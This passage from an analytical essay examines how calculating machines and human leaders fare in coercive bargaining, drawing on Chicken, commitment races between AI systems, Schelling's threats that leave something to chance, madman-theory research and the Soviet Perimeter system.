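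Even with short scripts, recognizing a friendly program 88% of the time may not be enough. If two friendly programs each mistake the other for an enemy 12% of the time, independently, and go straight when they do, they crash 1.4% of the time. That is more often than players who choose at random in the benchmark equilibrium.

Program equilibrium also doesn't determine who wins. When programs can read each other's code, a peaceful outcome is possible, but a program that always goes straight paired with one that always swerves is also an equilibrium.

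### Refusing to reward threats

The program that swerves only for its own copy illustrates the main reply to Schelling's driver, which is to refuse to give way to anyone who tries to exploit you, even though refusing leads to a crash. Governments that refuse to pay ransoms hope to deter kidnappers in a similar way, since nobody gains by kidnapping people whose government won't pay.

Suppose the owner announces what the machine will do if it sees that the driver's wheel is gone. If the driver keeps his wheel, the two play the benchmark equilibrium, which is worth −0.1 to each. The driver's payoff again comes first.

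| What the machine does if the wheel is gone | Driver throws it out | Driver keeps it | Driver's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves | 1, −1 | −0.1, −0.1 | Throw it out |
| Goes straight | −10, −10 | −0.1, −0.1 | Keep it |
| Goes straight 11% of the time | −0.21, −1.99 | −0.1, −0.1 | Keep it |

A driver who believes the machine's announcement keeps his steering wheel unless the machine has promised to swerve. A machine that refuses to swerve therefore loses 0.1 on average, while one that gives in loses 1 every time.

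Some drivers will throw out their steering wheels anyway, because they have not heard the announcement, do not believe it, or are stubborn. Against them, a machine that always refuses loses 10. With these payoffs, always refusing is better than giving in only if fewer than about 1 driver in 11 does this. If the loss from a crash were 1,000, the limit would be about 1 in 1,000. A government that would rather refuse than give in during a nuclear crisis needs to be very confident that its rival is listening.

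Some defenders of refusal prefer the milder version in the last row of the table, where the machine refuses just often enough to make the threat unprofitable. It loses about 2 against a driver who commits regardless, but it still does better than always giving in if fewer than about 48% of drivers commit that way. That figure hardly changes if a crash means a loss of 1,000, because the machine then needs to refuse only slightly more than once in 1,000 times. But the driver has to believe that the machine will really choose at random, and its owner has to accept that every such threat carries some risk of disaster.

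Either kind of refusal conflicts with the definition of a calculating machine. Once the other driver's wheel is gone, swerving gives the better result, so a machine that picks the best result from that point on will swerve. Refusing makes sense only as a policy chosen before anyone makes a threat. The machine also has to take into account how the situation arose. If the other driver's steering failed by accident, refusing to swerve causes a crash and deters nobody. The machine that guarded territory in the last section also failed to take into account how it had come to hold only 15 slices.

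A machine that refuses to give in to threats therefore needs a definition of a threat, and a rival will look for gaps in it. He might throw out his steering wheel and call it an accident. He might also avoid learning the machine's policy, which deters only people who know about it. A driver who could prove he had never heard of the policy would be harder to deter, and crashing into him would achieve nothing except to warn others.

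### Commitments with conditions

Unlike a fixed rule to go straight or swerve, a conditional commitment can adapt to the opponent, because it specifies in advance how a player will respond to different commitments by the other side. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AI systems, called Alice and Bob, might use such commitments in any dispute over resources. DiGiovanni works at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent disastrous conflict between AI systems.

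At first, neither system knows what the other will do. At this stage, each can commit to limits on the program it will eventually use, such as never accepting less than half, and try to let the other verify the commitment. It can also open or close channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments, or prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

The second stage begins when each player knows which single program the other has committed to. Each program then outputs a demand and the action it will take if they fail to agree, and it can base both on information about the other program. If the demands are compatible, the players split the resource accordingly. If not, each program takes the action it specified, such as walking away or fighting.

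DiGiovanni gives a simple example of a program for Alice. If she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands if she stuck to them, she demands everything. Otherwise she accepts no less than 50% and fights if they disagree.

If Bob's program always accepts an offer that is better for it than fighting, Alice can prove that it would give way, so she takes the whole resource. If Bob has an exact copy of Alice's program, neither can prove that the other would accept less than 50%, so they split it equally. If Bob has locked in a demand for 70%, Alice's program refuses the remaining 30% and they fight.

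The first Bob is the calculating machine that critics worry about. Alice exploits him because he made no commitment of his own and would accept anything better than a fight. The copy calculates no better, but its owner limited in advance what it could accept. Conditional commitments thus keep a calculating machine from being exploited without requiring it to bully everyone. They also let two cautious parties reach a fair deal that neither would risk offering unconditionally.

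They can't deal with the third Bob, because Alice's program works only if he sees it, or expects something like it, before he locks in his 70%.

### The race to commit

That gives both Alice and Bob a reason to commit early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care, for example, whether someone else's malice created their options. Such an agent gives in to any commitment it learns about before making its own. Each agent therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, and may do so before thinking the matter through.

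Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, and each regards the other's reasonable demand as an attack, though neither intended to be aggressive. Two copies of Alice's program could likewise go to war over 5% of the resource if one owner had set the minimum share at 50% and the other at 55%.

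The payoffs from Chicken give a sense of how much players could lose in a race to commit. Suppose that before the ordinary game each player gets one chance to throw out its steering wheel, without seeing whether the other is doing the same. Each then sees what the other did. If only one player has thrown out its wheel, the other swerves. If both have, they crash. If neither has, they play the benchmark equilibrium, which gives each −0.1. Let q be the probability that each throws out its wheel. Throwing it out yields 1 − 11q on average, and keeping it yields −q − 0.1(1 − q). The two are equal when q is about 0.109.

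The overall risk of a crash rises from 1% to about 2%, and each player averages −0.2. The opportunity to commit would help a player who alone had it, but it makes both players worse off when both have it. With ten such opportunities in a row, the risk of a crash rises to about 8%. As the number of opportunities grows, the risk approaches 10% and the average payoff approaches −1, which is what a player would get by always giving way to a committed opponent. Software that can commit in milliseconds could have many such opportunities in a short crisis.

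The players could avoid this if they both expected the same one to commit first. DiGiovanni's model deliberately does not assume that. His agents may estimate each other's commitments poorly, and they need not reach an equilibrium. Leaving the assumption out seems safer for two systems from rival countries in their first serious crisis, because they have no history from which to judge which one should give way.

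An agent might try to escape the race to commit first by refusing to learn what its opponent has done. In DiGiovanni's model, Alice can close her information channel until she is ready to commit to the program she wants. Bob gains nothing by committing to a high demand if he knows she won't learn of it in time for it to influence her. In Chicken, this is like wearing a blindfold, which gives the other driver less reason to throw out his steering wheel if he sees it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky because Bob might do the same. If he does, they could still crash, even though neither can intimidate the other.

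Limiting the damage from incompatible demands may be easier than preventing them. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) presents programs that can renegotiate. Each player submits a default program and a rule for which outcomes it would accept in place of a bad one. The programs first work out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be a crash, and both rules point to the same better outcome, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, the programs choose that outcome instead. If the rules point to different outcomes, or one player has no such rule, the programs follow their defaults.

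Under fairly mild assumptions about what the players believe, each prefers a program that can renegotiate, and each is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to get its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In this game of Chicken that lowest payoff is −1, so renegotiation prevents a loss of 10, but a player may still lose 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation does not guarantee more than this minimum. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, summarise the result as showing that agents which are transparent enough to each other have individual incentives to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures.

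Renegotiation has mixed effects on coercion. It makes refusing a threat less dangerous, which helps the machine, but it also makes issuing one less dangerous, and a rival who expects renegotiation to prevent a crash might demand more. Who swerves still depends on the commitments each side made beforehand.

Nobody has a general solution to commitment races. The April 2025 forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed one, but its author soon added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* reports early tests of whether current AI models are willing to make commitments that would rule out later renegotiation, and says the center's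 very limited capacity is holding back the work.

Most of these remedies require each side to have a program the other can read. DiGiovanni's model also assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. A human leader facing a military machine has no source code for it to read, and may not know how far he would go. The machine could publish a commitment to swerve if he does, but it would have to judge from his statements and troop movements whether he could still swerve.

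## What does a machine lose if no one can think it mad?

A human leader might lose his temper or decide that honour matters more than survival, and a rival who can't rule this out may be more cautious. A calculating machine loses this protection if a rival can work out how it makes decisions. How much that matters depends on how much seeming mad strengthens a threat. Economists took up that question in the 1950s, and political scientists have since tested their answers on real leaders.

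### From blackmail to the madman

In March 1959 Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, gave a series of public lectures in Boston on coercion, including one on blackmail. In his account, the victim compares what he loses by paying with the chance of a larger loss if he refuses. The blackmailer therefore only has to convince him that the punishment is likely enough, not that it is certain.

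The earlier example of a machine guarding 20 slices of territory shows how likely that is. An attacker gains 5 by taking one slice and loses 32 if the machine fights. If he puts the chance of a fight at f, he expects

5(1 − f) − 32f = 5 − 37f

This is negative when f exceeds 5/37, or about 14%. A defender with every reason to give way is therefore safe if the attacker thinks there is a 14% chance that it won't.

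In his lecture of 26 March, "The Political Uses of Madness", Ellsberg considered where that chance could come from when carrying out the threat would ruin the person who made it. A leader might seem unpredictable, or seem not to weigh consequences as other people do. Ellsberg's main example was Hitler, who took Austria and much of Czechoslovakia without a war. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, wrote in 1962 that it might help to "look a little crazy" if you wanted an adversary to stand down.

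Richard Nixon named the idea the "madman theory". According to the memoir of his aide H. R. Haldeman, Nixon said in 1968 that he wanted the North Vietnamese to think he "might do anything to stop the war". His staff would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that nobody could restrain him when he was angry, and that he had his hand on the nuclear button.

### A risk that nobody controls

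Schelling described a different way to make a ruinous threat believable without anyone seeming mad. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he called it "the threat that leaves something to chance". He later imagined two climbers roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can convincingly threaten to jump, because he would die too. But either can move towards loose ground where both might slip, and the other may give way to end the danger.

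Suppose the attacker lands on a slice and the machine can send patrol boats to push him off. The boats will succeed unless a collision starts a war, which happens with probability r. The machine loses 5 if it lets the landing pass and 32r on average if it sends the boats, so it sends them whenever r is below 5/32, or about 16%. It would never accept certain war to defend one slice, but it would accept a 10% chance of war. An attacker who read its code would see that it would send the boats at that risk, and would have no reason to land.

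Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, distinguish playing the madman from ordinary nuclear brinkmanship. In ordinary brinkmanship, the danger comes from things outside a leader's control, such as a rogue commander, an accident or a garbled message. The madman has to go further and persuade his opponent that he might start the war himself, even while he is still in control of events.

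A machine with no reputation for madness can therefore still use Schelling's kind of threat, although two things could weaken the threat. First, if the machine steers its boats so well that they never collide with anything, it removes the danger that made the attacker leave. Its owner would then have to rely on the attacker's crews being clumsy, or leave some danger in on purpose. Second, a rival who can read the machine's limit of 16% might send more ships or jam the radios until the chance of war reaches 20%. The machine would then keep its boats in port. A human commander has a limit too, but his rival has to guess it and may die if he guesses wrong.

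### The value of a small doubt

Game theorists used a story about shops to work out what such guesses are worth. In 1978 Reinhard Selten, a German economist, described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 there and he earns 1 elsewhere. If he opens and the chain tolerates him, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, both earn nothing.

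In the last town, the chain has no later competitors to scare off, so a rational chain would take the 2 rather than fight. Backward induction, which also settled the 20-slice contest, leads it to do the same in every earlier town. All 20 competitors open, the chain tolerates each of them, and it earns 40. Frightening off the first 17 would have earned it 91. Selten called this a paradox because he found the reasoning correct but still thought a sensible chain would fight early to scare off the rest.

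In 1982 the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that the paradox depends on competitors being certain what kind of chain they face. Suppose each competitor thinks there is a small chance that the chain is run by someone who always fights, whatever the losses. An ordinary, calculating chain then has a reason to fight in the early towns, because tolerating even one competitor would show everyone that it is ordinary, and the rest would move in. Each competitor can foresee the fight, so he stays out.

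Applying Kreps and Wilson's solution to Selten's payoffs gives these results for a chain that is in fact perfectly rational.

| Chance, in competitors' minds, that the chain always fights | Competitors who are sure to stay out | What an ordinary chain earns on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 20 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 11 of 20 | 73 |
| 1% | 14 of 20 | 82 |
| 10% | 17 of 20 | 91 |

A competitor stays out if he thinks a price war is at least 50% likely. With n towns left, counting his own, an initial doubt about the chain's sanity of more than (1/2)ⁿ is enough to keep him out. With 20 towns left, that threshold is about one in a million. Near the end, the threshold rises above the initial doubt, so competitors begin to open shops, and the ordinary chain fights only some of them.

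If competitors could read the chain's plans, their doubt would disappear and the chain would be back in the top row of the table. This is the best formal case that a readable machine is easier to coerce. The disadvantage comes from transparency rather than calculation, because the chain that earns 82 is as calculating as the one that earns 40. It fights in the early towns because fighting is profitable, and a calculating machine whose owner keeps its code secret could do the same.

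Secrecy also has a disadvantage, because an owner who hides the program can't commit by showing a rival that it never gives way, as owners did in the last section. If competitors could see that the chain would always fight, all 20 would stay out and it would earn 100. An owner therefore does best with a machine that everyone can see will always fight, and worst with one that everyone can see will reconsider in every town.

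The models also assume that people suspect the kind of fault that makes them cautious. Competitors worry that the chain may be too fierce, never that it may be too meek. Someone who doubts a self-driving car may wonder whether it has seen him, which makes him careful. But a general who doubts a rival's new software might suspect that it will freeze in a crisis, which would encourage him to attack.

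### Anger as a guarantee

People usually hit back because they are angry, not because they are protecting a reputation. Robert Frank, an American economist, argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that this anger can serve them well. In one of his examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase. If somebody steals it, he can have the thief jailed, but he will lose $300 in earnings by spending the day in court. A thief will take the briefcase if he thinks the owner cares only about money, but will leave it alone if he thinks the owner will be furious and go to court anyway. In that case, the owner keeps both his briefcase and his day's pay.

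Jack Hirshleifer had made a similar argument the year before, and applied it to promises as well as threats. Anger makes it believable that a person will punish a wrong when doing so no longer benefits him, and gratitude or affection makes it believable that he will return a favour when he could get away with not returning it. In both cases, he must be unable to turn the emotion off at will.

Nuclear retaliation is the extreme case. Destroying the enemy's cities will not bring back a country's own, so a purely forward-looking leader might see no point in it. Rose McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi argued in 2017 that the human desire for revenge supplies the missing motive. Attackers expect retaliation because they know how people feel about those who hurt them, and because they would want revenge themselves in the victim's place.

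A machine has none of this unless somebody builds it in, which may not be hard. Suppose the owner sets the machine's goals so that punishing a theft is worth 28 to it, on top of the 5 that the slice is worth. Fighting is now worth 33 to the machine, and it would lose only 32 in a fight, so it fights for every slice. It still calculates and feels nothing. A rival who reads the code will find the threat more believable than a person's visible anger, which can be faked.

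Rivals look for signs that madness is faked. Seitz and Talmadge describe a meeting in Moscow between Nixon, then vice-president, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Khrushchev pounded the table until his veins bulged, but Nixon decided it was all for show.

The way anger ends would be harder for an owner to copy. Anger fades with time, and an apology or a good explanation can end it sooner. People are also usually less angry about an accident than about an insult. A machine programmed to value punishment at 28 will pursue it until someone changes the number, unless its designers have also specified which harms deserve punishment and what makes up for them.

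### Do leaders who seem mad get their way?

If seeming mad helped leaders greatly, those who seemed mad should do well in disputes. McManus (2019), in *Crazy Like a Fox*, ran the first large statistical test of this. She used news reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness. She then examined whether leaders with this reputation were better at deterring military disputes, and whether opponents resisted less when these leaders started disputes. McManus (2020) published corrected results because a coding error had affected her measure of relative military power.

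The deterrence data contain 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, and in about 0.7% of them one leader started a militarized dispute with the other. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were targets more often than leaders with none, and those with a slight reputation were targets about 1.4 times as often as leaders with none. This is the opposite of what we would expect from Ellsberg's argument. McManus found the same result for strong reputations in nearly all of her checks, including one that used only news sources from outside the United States.

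The second set of data covers 759 disputes, and in 42% the target responded with military action of its own. Targets were more likely to do so when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. This finding is less reliable because such leaders started only about 2% of the disputes, or roughly 15, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged each leader's reputation over five or ten years instead of using the year before.

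The corrected results do give the madman theory some support. A slight reputation for madness made the target less likely to resist when the leader's country held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military strength. McManus concludes that such a reputation seems to help mainly militarily weak leaders whom others regard as only slightly mad.

Leaders don't acquire reputations for madness at random. A ruler may look mad because he does things that would make him enemies even without the reputation. McManus controls for how many disputes each leader had recently started, but no set of controls can cover everything that made Saddam Hussein unusual, and he appears in 12 of the 20 observations that most influenced her deterrence results.

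Experiments avoid that problem, because the researcher decides which leader looks mad. Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius* and found clearer support for the theory than most earlier work had. Perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries, but it also did significant damage at home, which could cancel out those advantages. Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* explains that voters value competence and turn against a leader they think may be crazy, and that foreign governments notice his unpopularity and doubt he can sustain the action he has threatened.

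Voters who dislike an erratic president would probably be no happier with a president who bought an erratic machine.

### How the act fails

Historical cases show how a leader's attempt to seem mad can be misunderstood. Nixon tried his madman theory in October 1969, when he put part of America's nuclear force on alert to frighten the Soviet Union into putting pressure on North Vietnam. He chose forces whose movements the American public and allies would not notice. Soviet officials saw that something was happening but, according to Seitz and Talmadge, had no idea why. Some evidence suggests that they connected it with their border conflict with China. North Vietnam conceded nothing, and the alert led to a near-accident with a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear weapons.

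Khrushchev played the madman more convincingly. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to negotiate over Berlin and threatened war if they refused. The British foreign secretary thought him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything", and the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, expected irrational acts from him. Western governments still didn't believe he would deliberately start a nuclear war over the city. He tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961, and ordered the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time the Soviet Union tested it, he had dropped the demand and walled off West Berlin instead.

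Latham (2026) observes that the White House seems to regard unpredictability as an asset, and Donald Trump has openly tried to appear unpredictable. In 2017 he told his trade negotiator to tell South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute" rather than give it a 30-day deadline for concessions. In April 2025 he imposed tariffs on much of the world, then paused many of them for 90 days before he had made any deals. He later cut the tariff on Chinese goods from 145% to 30% without getting any substantial concession in return.

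Seitz and Talmadge (2025), in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, conclude that Trump has a reputation for being reckless but still sensitive to losses. They accept that he won concessions from Britain but attribute them to America's economic strength. His threats to Iran followed a similar course. The Bulwark's *'Madman Theory' Confronts a Real Madman* recounts that he threatened to eradicate Iranian civilization, then agreed to a ceasefire that left the status of the Strait of Hormuz unclear.

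Seitz and Talmadge chose cases in which a leader was conspicuously trying to look mad, and leaders may try this mainly when better methods have failed. Nixon, for example, was desperate to end a war he could not win. The cases show several ways the act can go wrong, but not how the same leaders would have done without it.

Neither the cases nor the statistics measure exactly what a machine would lose. They compare leaders who seem mad with leaders who seem normal, and rivals have never been entirely certain about a normal leader either. Kennedy, for example, might have lost his temper. In the chain-store models, the first 1% of doubt is worth more than any added afterwards. Raising the doubt from nothing to 1% brings the chain another 42, while raising it from 1% to 10% brings only 9 more. A fully predictable machine could therefore lose something valuable even if a reputation for madness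 does not help human leaders. Studies of human leaders cannot test this directly, because no leader has ever been that predictable.

### Why madness spoils the promise

Madness also makes the assurance behind a threat harder to believe. McManus (2025) describes a trade-off in which a reputation for madness makes threats more credible but promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong.

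The attacker's calculation shows how much this matters. Let f again be the chance that the machine fights if he takes a slice, and let g be the chance that it attacks him even if he takes nothing. He expects 5 − 37f if he takes the slice and −32g if he doesn't, so he holds back only if

37f − 32g > 5

If the machine never attacks without cause, g is zero and the threshold for f is the earlier 14%. If there is a 10% chance that it will attack without cause, f has to exceed 22%. A machine that retaliates against 20% of thefts and leaves everyone else alone therefore deters this attacker, but one that retaliates against 30% of thefts and also attacks 20% of innocent neighbours does not. The second machine is more dangerous, but refraining from theft lowers his risk of being attacked by only 10 percentage points, compared with 20 for the first.

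McManus distinguishes madness about one issue from madness in all of a leader's behavior. A leader who loses all sense of proportion over a single province can still be trusted to calm down once he has it. Opponents of a leader who seems mad about everything expect more outlandish demands after each concession. Seitz and Talmadge point out that he becomes quite predictable in this respect, and that his opponents may decide to confront him early. They cite McManus's account of the American decisions to bomb Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 1986 and invade Saddam Hussein's Iraq in 2003. The United States was far stronger than either country, so we can learn little from these cases about what a weaker opponent would do.

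Assurance can also fail between governments that nobody regards as insane. Trump withdrew in 2018 from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. Seitz and Talmadge ask why Iran would then sign another agreement with him. They think Kim Jong Un probably drew a similar conclusion about giving up North Korea's nuclear weapons, though they admit that nobody can prove it.

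On this point a calculating machine may have an advantage over people. A rival who can read its code can check that g is zero. He can't check that g will stay zero, because a machine that keeps the peace only while it benefits from peace may attack when circumstances change, and its owner can replace the code. But he doesn't have to wonder about its mood. Sandeep Baliga, an economist at Northwestern University, rejects most of the madman theory for a related reason. According to Kellogg Insight, he thinks consistent behaviour deters better than unpredictability because opponents come to believe that you will keep your word.

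### A machine can roll dice

A machine doesn't have to seem mad to be unpredictable. Its owner can give it a rule that says, "If anyone takes a slice, fight with a probability of 14%," and publish the rule. As with the randomizing program for Chicken, a rival who reads the code learns only the odds. As long as the draw comes from a source he can't predict, such as radioactive decay, the machine has recovered the doubt that transparency took away. It has also kept g at zero, which the madman can't do. (Machines can be erratic without such a rule, as Google's Gemini 3 Flash was in the simulated crises that a later section describes.)

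The machine has to repeat the draw for every slice. If it drew only once, at the first slice, and then gave up the other 19 without a fight, the attacker would risk 32 to win 100. He would go ahead unless the chance of a fight was above 76%. If the machine draws again at every slice, with a 14% chance of a fight each time, no slice is worth taking, including the last.

The owner also needs a margin above 14%, because 14% is enough only if he is right about what the slice is worth to his rival. If it is worth 10 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 10/42, or 24%. An officer hoping for promotion may value it even more. Raising the odds does no harm while everybody holds back, but each increase makes a mistake more dangerous.

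The rule needs a commitment, as does a refusal to swerve in Chicken. A machine that considered only the current slice would ignore a draw that came up "fight", so the owner has to make the draw binding, for instance by using hardware that nobody can override during a crisis.

A rival will find it hard to tell from experience whether the commitment is real. A machine that really does fight 14% of the time has a 22% chance of letting ten seizures in a row pass. A rival who saw ten go unanswered might conclude that the rule was a bluff, attempt an eleventh and start a war. Inspecting the hardware would be a better test, if the owner allowed it.

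Because the rule risks war, the machine loses 8.8 on average when an attacker takes a slice in spite of it, compared with 5 if it had let the slice go. The loss is usually small but occasionally disastrous. Over a single slice, the rule is still better than conceding every time, provided that it deters at least 43% of would-be attackers. If someone ignored the rule once a year, war within five years would be more likely than not.

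Some of those wars would begin by mistake. Fishermen drift across borders and sensors misread the weather, and each time the machine took such an event for a seizure of territory, it would run a 14% risk of starting a war over nothing. Its owner could tell it to confirm a seizure before responding, but an attacker would then disguise his soldiers as fishermen. If the machine did start a war, the government would have to explain to its citizens that they were at war because of a random draw, over a slice of territory that was not nearly worth a war.

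## When does a predictable response deter attack?

The last machine rolled dice because a rival who read an ordinary machine's code would see that it gave way, and would press his demands. Suppose the code shows instead that the machine fights for every slice. The rival would gain 5 if it gave way, but he loses 32 if it fights. Because he can predict that it will fight, he has no reason to test it and leaves it alone.

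If a machine would give way, it benefits when a rival is unsure whether it will fight, because he will not land if he sees more than a 14% chance of a fight. But the same doubt can lead him to attack a machine that is certain to fight. If he puts the chance at 10%, he expects to gain 1.3 on average by landing, and he then starts a war that leaves both sides worse off.

North Korea may have invaded South Korea in 1950 partly because the American response was hard to predict. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, had described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea, although he added that obligations to the United Nations would cover such a country. When North Korea invaded, the United States went to war. Schelling thought that nobody could have confidently predicted this a month before the invasion, because it depended on who was advising the president and on other world events.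 He knew of no decisive evidence that Acheson's speech encouraged the attack, but whoever ordered it apparently expected a much easier war.

A calculating machine has trouble keeping to a fixed response, just as it has trouble refusing to swerve in Chicken, because it would check whether the response was the right policy. Schelling remarks that nobody supposed Winston Churchill had sat up all night making that check before he said the British would fight on the beaches.

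The machine's owner can make fighting worth more to it, as in the last section, or take the decision away from it. Governments have tried to take similar decisions away from people. A Swiss order of April 1940, which every soldier carried in his service book, said that Switzerland would fight if attacked and that any order to the contrary was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb the country in retaliation. Schelling suspected that both orders were mainly meant to maintain discipline and morale, but an invader who knew of them would have had less hope of frightening the government into surrender.

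### The little black box

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a more extreme way of giving up a decision. Schelling imagines a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, each time with a known probability of setting off total war. He shows the Russians how the box works, tells them it will keep running until they meet his demands, and proves to them that he can't stop it.

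An example shows why it matters whether the owner can stop the box. Suppose the box spins once a day, each spin has a 1% chance of starting a war, and the enemy would lose 1,000 in a war but only 50 by meeting the demands. If nobody can stop the box, waiting only adds to the risk of war, so he complies at once. If the owner can switch it off, the enemy may hope that the owner will give up first. Waiting a day then makes sense if he thinks the chance that the owner will give up after the next spin is more than about 19%. If the owner doesn't give up and the enemy holds out for 30 days, the chance of war reaches 26%.

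Schelling argued in a footnote that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the enemy has to test its owner in a war of nerves, and that a shorter war of nerves means fewer spins. Making a threat impossible to call off may therefore make it safer for both sides.

The box still has to be slow enough for the enemy to comply. If the demands are worth 50 to the owner and he would also lose 1,000 in a war, he should start the box only if the total risk stays below about 5%. At 1% a day, that gives the enemy four days. The enemy might release a ship in that time, but could hardly withdraw an army from Hungary, the demand in another of Schelling's examples.

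Schelling's box is a tool of compellence. It endangers everyone from the moment its owner starts it, whereas a machine built to retaliate does nothing until somebody attacks. Johnson also applies the footnote to retaliation, and part of the reasoning still holds, since an enemy who can't hope the response will be called off has little to learn by testing the threat. The limit on the size of the threat does not apply. Schelling says that an excessive threat in ordinary deterrence may be superfluous but doesn't defeat its purpose, because nothing happens unless the enemy acts, though this is true only if the machine never makes a mistake.

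Johnson mentions another possible benefit. When the danger comes from a mechanism that neither leader controls, a leader who backs down may lose less face than one who loses a test of wills.

### What both sides gain from a known response

China and the United States might have avoided fighting each other in Korea if they had understood each other better. As American forces advanced north in the autumn of 1950, China tried to warn that it would fight to stop them from occupying all of North Korea. The Americans missed the warning, misunderstood it or did not believe it, and spread out their troops in a way that Schelling is sure they would have avoided if they had understood. A published rule stating which line the Americans must not cross and how China would respond would have been harder to misread, although the Americans would still have had to believe it.

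A cautious neighbour who knows where the line is can also safely fish or hold exercises on his own side, without worrying about the mood of the commander on duty. As an earlier section showed, a less cautious neighbour will use the same knowledge to go right up to the line without crossing it.

Predictable behaviour also supports the assurance that accompanies a threat. Schelling points out that when a threat is meant to keep someone where he is, the assurance becomes more believable every day that he stays back and nobody shoots. This is harder with a demand to retreat. A man who moves back a mile has no such evidence that he won't be told to move a second, unless the person threatening him has a long record of keeping his word.

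A threat without an assurance can provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Schelling describes a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Two governments that fear a surprise attack face the same problem. A machine with readable code could ease that fear, within the limits described in the last section, because the other government could check that the machine never fires first.

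A clear demand can also be harder to give in to. In 1965 the American press criticized President Lyndon Johnson for not saying exactly what North Vietnam had to do to stop the bombing. Schelling saw a possible advantage in this vagueness. When a demand is precise and public, any journalist can recognize compliance, and a government may keep fighting to avoid the humiliation. A machine that published all its terms would create this problem each time it demanded something. The problem would be smaller when the machine only told others to leave things as they were, since a government that does nothing can claim it never meant to act.

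### A clear line in Berlin and a vague one at Quemoy

West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and its garrison of 12,000 Allied troops, including 7,000 Americans, could not have stopped the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote of the troops. Their deaths would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. Western soldiers occupied the area, and it was too small for even a minor encroachment to be overlooked. The Soviet Union never sent its army into West Berlin.

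The Western promise was weaker for the city as a whole. When East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, Western governments could decide that they had never promised to prevent it by force, and they did. Schelling thinks the Soviet Union probably expected them to.

American policy on Quemoy was deliberately vague. The island lies just off the Chinese coast, and Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept it when they lost the mainland and retreated to Formosa (now usually called Taiwan). The United States was committed to defending Formosa, but President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that they might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, depending on whether they judged it to be part of an attack on Formosa. From 1958 China kept the island under military pressure that it could raise or lower as it liked. This made it hard for the Americans to leave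 without seeming to run away, and it seemed to Schelling that China enjoyed their discomfort.

China never took Quemoy, so the vague American commitment did not lead to disaster. Chiang may deserve some of the credit, because he moved many of his best troops to the island, where they would have found it very hard to escape an attack. The United States also cared far more about Berlin than about Quemoy, so the difference in how clearly it stated its commitments can't explain everything that followed. The Berlin Wall is a better comparison, because the same governments faced the same opponent in the same city and gave way where their promise was unclear.

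Uncertainty also helped deter an attack on Berlin. Everyone knew where the line was, but nobody knew how a war would develop once the garrison was fighting. Schelling argues that keeping an enemy guessing works only when he is not guessing about your motives. A government that says it may retaliate admits that it still has a choice, and the enemy can then work out which option it would prefer. An enemy who can read a machine's goals can work out its preference exactly. A calculating machine would therefore gain little from a vague promise like the one about Quemoy, but its rival would still have to worry about how a battle in Berlin might spread.

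### Perimeter and the men in the bunker

The best-known attempt to make nuclear retaliation predictable is the Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Accounts of it differ. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it did nothing until somebody activated it. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and its communications link with the country's leaders was dead, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

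Perimeter transferred the authority to retaliate automatically, but a person still had to use it, so the system was not a true doomsday machine. It was meant to address the fear that the United States might try to win a nuclear war by killing the Soviet leaders before they could order a reply. American planners could no longer assume that this would work, though they might still have hoped that the official in the bunker would refuse to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz say the system may still be active in some form, and Johnson notes media claims that it now uses AI.

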